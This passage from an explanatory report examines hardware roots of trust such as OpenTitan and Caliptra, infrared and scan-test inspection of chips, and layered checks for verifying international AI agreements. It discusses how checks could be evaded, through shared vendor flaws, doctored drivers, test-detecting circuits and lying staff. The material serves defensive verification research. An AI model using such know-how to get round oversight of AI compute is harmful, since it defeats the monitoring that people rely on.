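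#### Products that contain them

Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025) announced that production of the OpenTitan chip had started. Thirteen months later, Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) reported that Chromebooks with the chip, which Nuvoton makes, were on sale. Google expected to start using the chip in its data centres later in 2026.

Caliptra's progress is harder to establish. Mains (2026), in *CHIPS Alliance 2025*, reports "widespread adoption" in chips for cloud computing, memory and storage, but names no products. ServeTheHome reports that ASPEED's AST2700, a chip for managing servers, includes Caliptra, and Axiado offers it as an option in its server-control chips. Neither runs AI models. The Caliptra specification, which CHIPS Alliance (2024) updated in July 2025, lists commitments to use Caliptra in AMD's server processors and in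 Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips. An evaluator should still ask whether a particular processor contains Caliptra, and which version.

#### What stays closed

| Part | Who supplies or controls it | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Logic and firmware source | Published by both projects | Outsiders can look for flaws |
| Fuses and memory around Caliptra | The chip maker and its factory | The fuses hold the root secret |
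| Noise source | The chip maker and its suppliers | Predictable numbers lead to guessable keys |
| Physical protection | The chip maker | It determines how hard the chip is to attack in a laboratory |
| Testing and set-up after manufacture | The chip maker and its contractors | Somebody could copy the root secret at this stage |
| Device certificates | The chip vendor | The vendor decides which chips count as genuine |

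The last three rows show that the vendor keeps a lot of control even when the design is open. A vendor that uses Caliptra still signs its firmware and certifies each chip's identity. According to the specification, somebody involved in manufacture might leak a chip's secret or give several chips the same one. Version 2 lets the chip generate the secret itself, which could prevent the vendor from keeping a copy, as AMD appears to do, but manufacturers can still supply the secret from outside.

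Caliptra also lets the chip's owner add fresh random data after delivery, which gives the chip a new key. A thief who had already copied the factory secret could not calculate that key. This protects a cloud company against a leak at the chip maker. It helps an evaluator less when the party being evaluated owns the server, because that party decides which new key to register.

Neither design changes how a processor encrypts its main memory, which was the weakness behind TEE.fail.

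#### What outsiders have found

Publishing the designs has already attracted useful scrutiny. Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute, attacked finished chips with lasers and tried to infer keys from physical traces of their activity, as described in its *OpenTitan Silicon Evaluation*. The test methods are public, so others can repeat the tests. The institute worked with the design teams at Google, lowRISC and Nuvoton, and its *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* reports that the work led to several improvements for future chips. Its account of the tests does not give the number of attacks that succeeded.

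In May 2026, the company Caspia reported 10 critical and more than 50 high-priority findings in Caliptra's design, according to SemiWiki. One type of weakness could make it easier for an attacker to push the chip into a protected state with a deliberate electrical fault. Caspia has a commercial interest in finding such problems, and a finding in a design does not prove that an attack would work. But Caliptra's developers and other researchers can check each claim against the published source, which they could not do with a secret design.

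### From the published design to a finished chip

A published design doesn't show whether the finished chip matches it. Engineers turn the logic into a layout of transistors and wires, a factory produces the chip, and contractors package and test it. Somebody could add a circuit at any of these stages. A Debian rebuilder can repeat a build on an ordinary computer and compare hashes, but a physical chip can't be hashed, and few people can make a second one to compare.

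*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists this gap as an unsolved problem. Even with a complete scan of a chip's layout, researchers still need a reliable way to check that the layout matches the published design.

#### Looking through the back of the chip

An electron microscope can show individual transistors, but the examiner has to strip away the layers above them, which destroys the chip. The result therefore applies to a sample, not to the chip in the evaluator's server. An X-ray method leaves the chip intact but needs a light source the size of a building.

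*Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) describes a cheaper way to inspect a chip already mounted on its circuit board. Silicon is opaque to visible light but lets some infrared through, so Huang shines infrared light through the back of the chip and photographs the lowest layer of metal with a modified digital camera. The method requires a package that leaves the back of the chip exposed, as many modern packages do.

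In one of Huang's photographs, a touchscreen chip 3.9 millimetres wide spans 2,330 pixels, so each pixel covers about 1.67 microns (thousandths of a millimetre). A logic gate in a chip made with 28-nanometre technology might be 0.8 microns tall, about half a pixel. The photograph could reveal a missing memory block or a large extra circuit, but not a change to a single gate.

Huang later built a machine that scans whole chips automatically. According to *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates*, a post on Huang's blog, bunniestudios, the machine has a reasonable chance of counting the gates in a 130-nanometre chip. At 22 nanometres, it can rule out more than a couple of dozen extra flip-flops (circuits that each store one bit). It reveals little about the wiring in the upper layers.

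Huang therefore proposes combining the photographs with a scan test, which feeds patterns of bits into the chip and checks the responses. A malicious chip could detect the test and give the right answers until it ended, but this would require extra gates, and the photographs limit how many the chip could contain.

| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Electron microscope | Changes to individual transistors in a sample | Differences between the sample and the chip in use |
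| X-ray imaging | Changes to the pattern of transistors and wires | Tampering while the chip travels to or from the laboratory |
| Infrared photograph | Missing or extra blocks, and large additions | Small additions and altered upper wiring |
| Scan test | Small groups of gates that give wrong answers | A circuit that behaves correctly only during tests |

Someone could also alter the doping, the small amounts of other elements that determine how a transistor behaves. Huang says electron microscopes, X-rays and infrared photographs would not detect this.

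The combined method needs manufacturers' cooperation, because they keep scan-test data secret and often permanently disable the test circuits before selling a chip. Huang expects the method to suit small security chips made with older technology. An evaluator could in principle inspect a separate security chip such as OpenTitan this way, but a Caliptra block inside an advanced AI processor would be much harder to check because its gates are smaller.

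Factories could also look for tampering as they make the chips. NIST (2026) summarises a talk by IBM's Effendi Leobandung on a method to do this with production-line data. A chip company could use the method to monitor its factory, but an outsider would need to trust whoever supplied the data.

### Six layers of checks

Nobody can fully verify a chip, so some researchers have looked for ways to limit the effect of a single bad one. Baker and colleagues study how rival states could check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI. For example, if a state promised to test powerful models before widespread use, others would want to know that it had not secretly trained and released one. They consider uses of thousands of AI chips over several months and propose six layers of checks, each of which could verify compliance by itself if fully developed.

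| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip security | AI chips securely log what they run | Serious security problems, including untrusted suppliers |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Instruments such as power meters estimate total computing, and trusted machines repeat some of the declared work | Several technical problems remain unsolved |
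| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations safely | Those who know may stay loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | States gather their own evidence | Third parties may be unable to check it |

Suppose a state declares that a data centre spent a month answering users' questions with an approved model. Trusted machines repeat a sample of the work and get the declared answers. But inspectors estimate from the power meters that the data centre did 1,000 units of computing, while the declared work needs only 700. They would ask what it did with the other 300, even if every chip had produced a valid attestation.

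Baker and colleagues conclude that on-chip security could eventually give the clearest view of what AI chips do, but that it faces "severe security challenges" and might require replacing existing chips. They expect states to be able to get around the on-chip and off-chip layers until researchers make substantial progress. The three layers that rely on people could start sooner, though nobody knows how well they would work.

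### When two checks fail together

Baker and colleagues call their six layers "largely independent". This matters because a second check adds less if it fails in the same cases as the first.

Suppose two checks each miss one violation in ten. Out of 1,000 violations, the first check misses 100. If the second check's failures have nothing to do with the first's, it misses a tenth of those 100, so 10 violations escape both:

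`0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or one in a hundred`

Now suppose both checks use chips from the same vendor, and a flaw in those chips makes both miss the same 50 violations. Each check still misses 100 in total, so its own record looks no worse. Each misses 50 of the other 950 violations, and about three of those misses overlap by chance. About 53 violations now escape both checks, more than five times as many as before.

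| Checks in use | Violations that escape all of them, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Two independent checks | 10 |
| Two checks with the shared flaw | 53 |
| Three checks with the shared flaw | 50 |
| Two checks with the shared flaw, plus an independent one that misses half | 26 |

Adding a third check on the same vendor's chips hardly helps. It is far more useful to add a check that fails independently of the existing ones, even a much weaker one such as a whistleblower programme that misses half of all violations.

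These figures hold only if violations coincide with the flaw by chance. A company that knew about the flaw could exploit it every time, and then all 1,000 violations would escape every check with that flaw.

#### How checks come to share a weakness

An evaluator who repeats a safety test on Nvidia's graphics processors and Google's AI chips may still depend on one company, AMD. Google's first AI chip for confidential computing runs alongside AMD server processors, according to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*. If the Nvidia machine also has an AMD processor, a flaw in AMD's attestation could undermine both results.

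Two monitoring programs could measure different things, such as the number of calculations and the amount of memory in use, but get both figures from the same graphics driver. A doctored driver could give them false figures that agree. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that engineers designed the counters in current Nvidia chips for debugging, not to resist tampering.

In AVERI's test of Gemini, Google was both the cloud operator and the verifier. Power readings from Google would have been more evidence from the same company. A meter that AVERI installed and sealed itself would have been more independent.

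OpenTitan and Caliptra are not fully independent, because Caliptra reuses some of OpenTitan's components. lowRISC and Google also work on testing Caliptra (CHIPS Alliance, 2026). The survey of hardware governance cites a proposal for a separate "guarantee processor" that monitors everything entering and leaving an AI chip. Its designers recommend basing it on OpenTitan or Caliptra. If the AI chip also contained Caliptra, one flaw might defeat both the chip's own security and the guarantee processor.

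The layers that rely on people can also fail together. If only a few loyal employees know about a violation, they may all fail to report it and lie in interviews. Inspectors should therefore choose checks that would fail for different reasons, instead of just adding more.

### How soon such checks could work

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the University of Oxford's AI governance initiative, examine whether verification could work under four pessimistic assumptions:

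1. Developers can spread the training of large models across many data centres with little loss of efficiency.
2. Better algorithms quickly increase what a given amount of computing can achieve.
3. Armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work.
4. Agreements may have to cover even that secret work.

Even so, Harack and colleagues find that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology. For example, states could already check that members of a joint project were using its shared resources as agreed. They would need about five years of serious effort before they could verify detailed rules on what data centres compute. They would have to install special-purpose verification devices in data centres and set up a separate data centre, inspected by both sides, to analyse confidential evidence. Checks on AI-enabled weapons would remain limited.

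This finding is compatible with Baker and colleagues' warning because it depends on states doing the work. It is a judgement about what states could build and does not describe a working system.

The survey of hardware governance rates 20 mechanisms. A mechanism rated "near-term" needs engineering but no fundamental research, while one rated "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype.

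| Mechanism | Feasibility rating |
|---|---|
| Cloud companies' usage and billing records | Deployable now |
| Power monitoring | Deployable now for rough detection; near-term for identifying AI work |
| Recognising AI training from usage patterns | Deployable now with cooperative operators; near-term against evasion |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term |
| Counting calculations inside AI chips | Requires R&D |

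Software has recognised AI training from usage patterns with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who try to disguise their work. The survey finds that the mechanisms treaties would need most are generally the least mature. These include counters inside chips, cryptographic proof of how a company trained a model, and hardware that enforces limits.

### Cost, secrecy and delay

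The most obvious objection is the cost of network taps, sensors and trusted machines, and the much higher cost of replacing insecure AI chips. Baker and colleagues reply that some taps and sensors could work with existing chips, and that only the largest users of computing would need them. New chips might need little extra circuitry. One proposal in the survey adds 10,000 security blocks of at most 40,000 transistors each to a chip the size of Nvidia's H100, which has 80 billion transistors. The blocks would add at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5%. This figure doesn't include the cost of designing and testing the blocks, and nobody has published how much a guarantee processor would slow down an AI chip.

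Few evaluators could justify six layers of checks for one safety score. It would be much cheaper to repeat the test on another vendor's hardware and send somebody to watch.

Secrecy is a harder problem, because a network tap could expose a company's model or a state's military plans to the inspectors. Harack and colleagues call this conflict between transparency and security the central political challenge for some agreements. Their jointly inspected data centre is meant to analyse the evidence without revealing it. Baker and colleagues similarly propose small clusters of computers that both sides can guard. Both sides would still need to trust the chips in these clusters, but they would have far fewer machines to inspect, and neither would control them alone.

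Inspections could also give too much power to whoever runs them. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action that uses the verification equipment.

Development time may be the most serious obstacle. The survey cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop counters for AI chips, then four more years before enough data centres have them, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips today, so a small number of agreements could cover most of the supply, but the survey warns that this may no longer be true by the time the counters are ready.

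States and evaluators can act before every layer is ready, starting with whistleblower programmes and interviews now and adding power meters before better AI chips arrive. The survey also argues that hardware only needs to reveal tampering, not prevent it. Nuclear inspectors work to a similar standard. Revealing tampering is easier than preventing it, but it works only against attacks that leave a trace. A seal on the server would not have revealed the extraction of AMD's root secret, because the attack needed only software.
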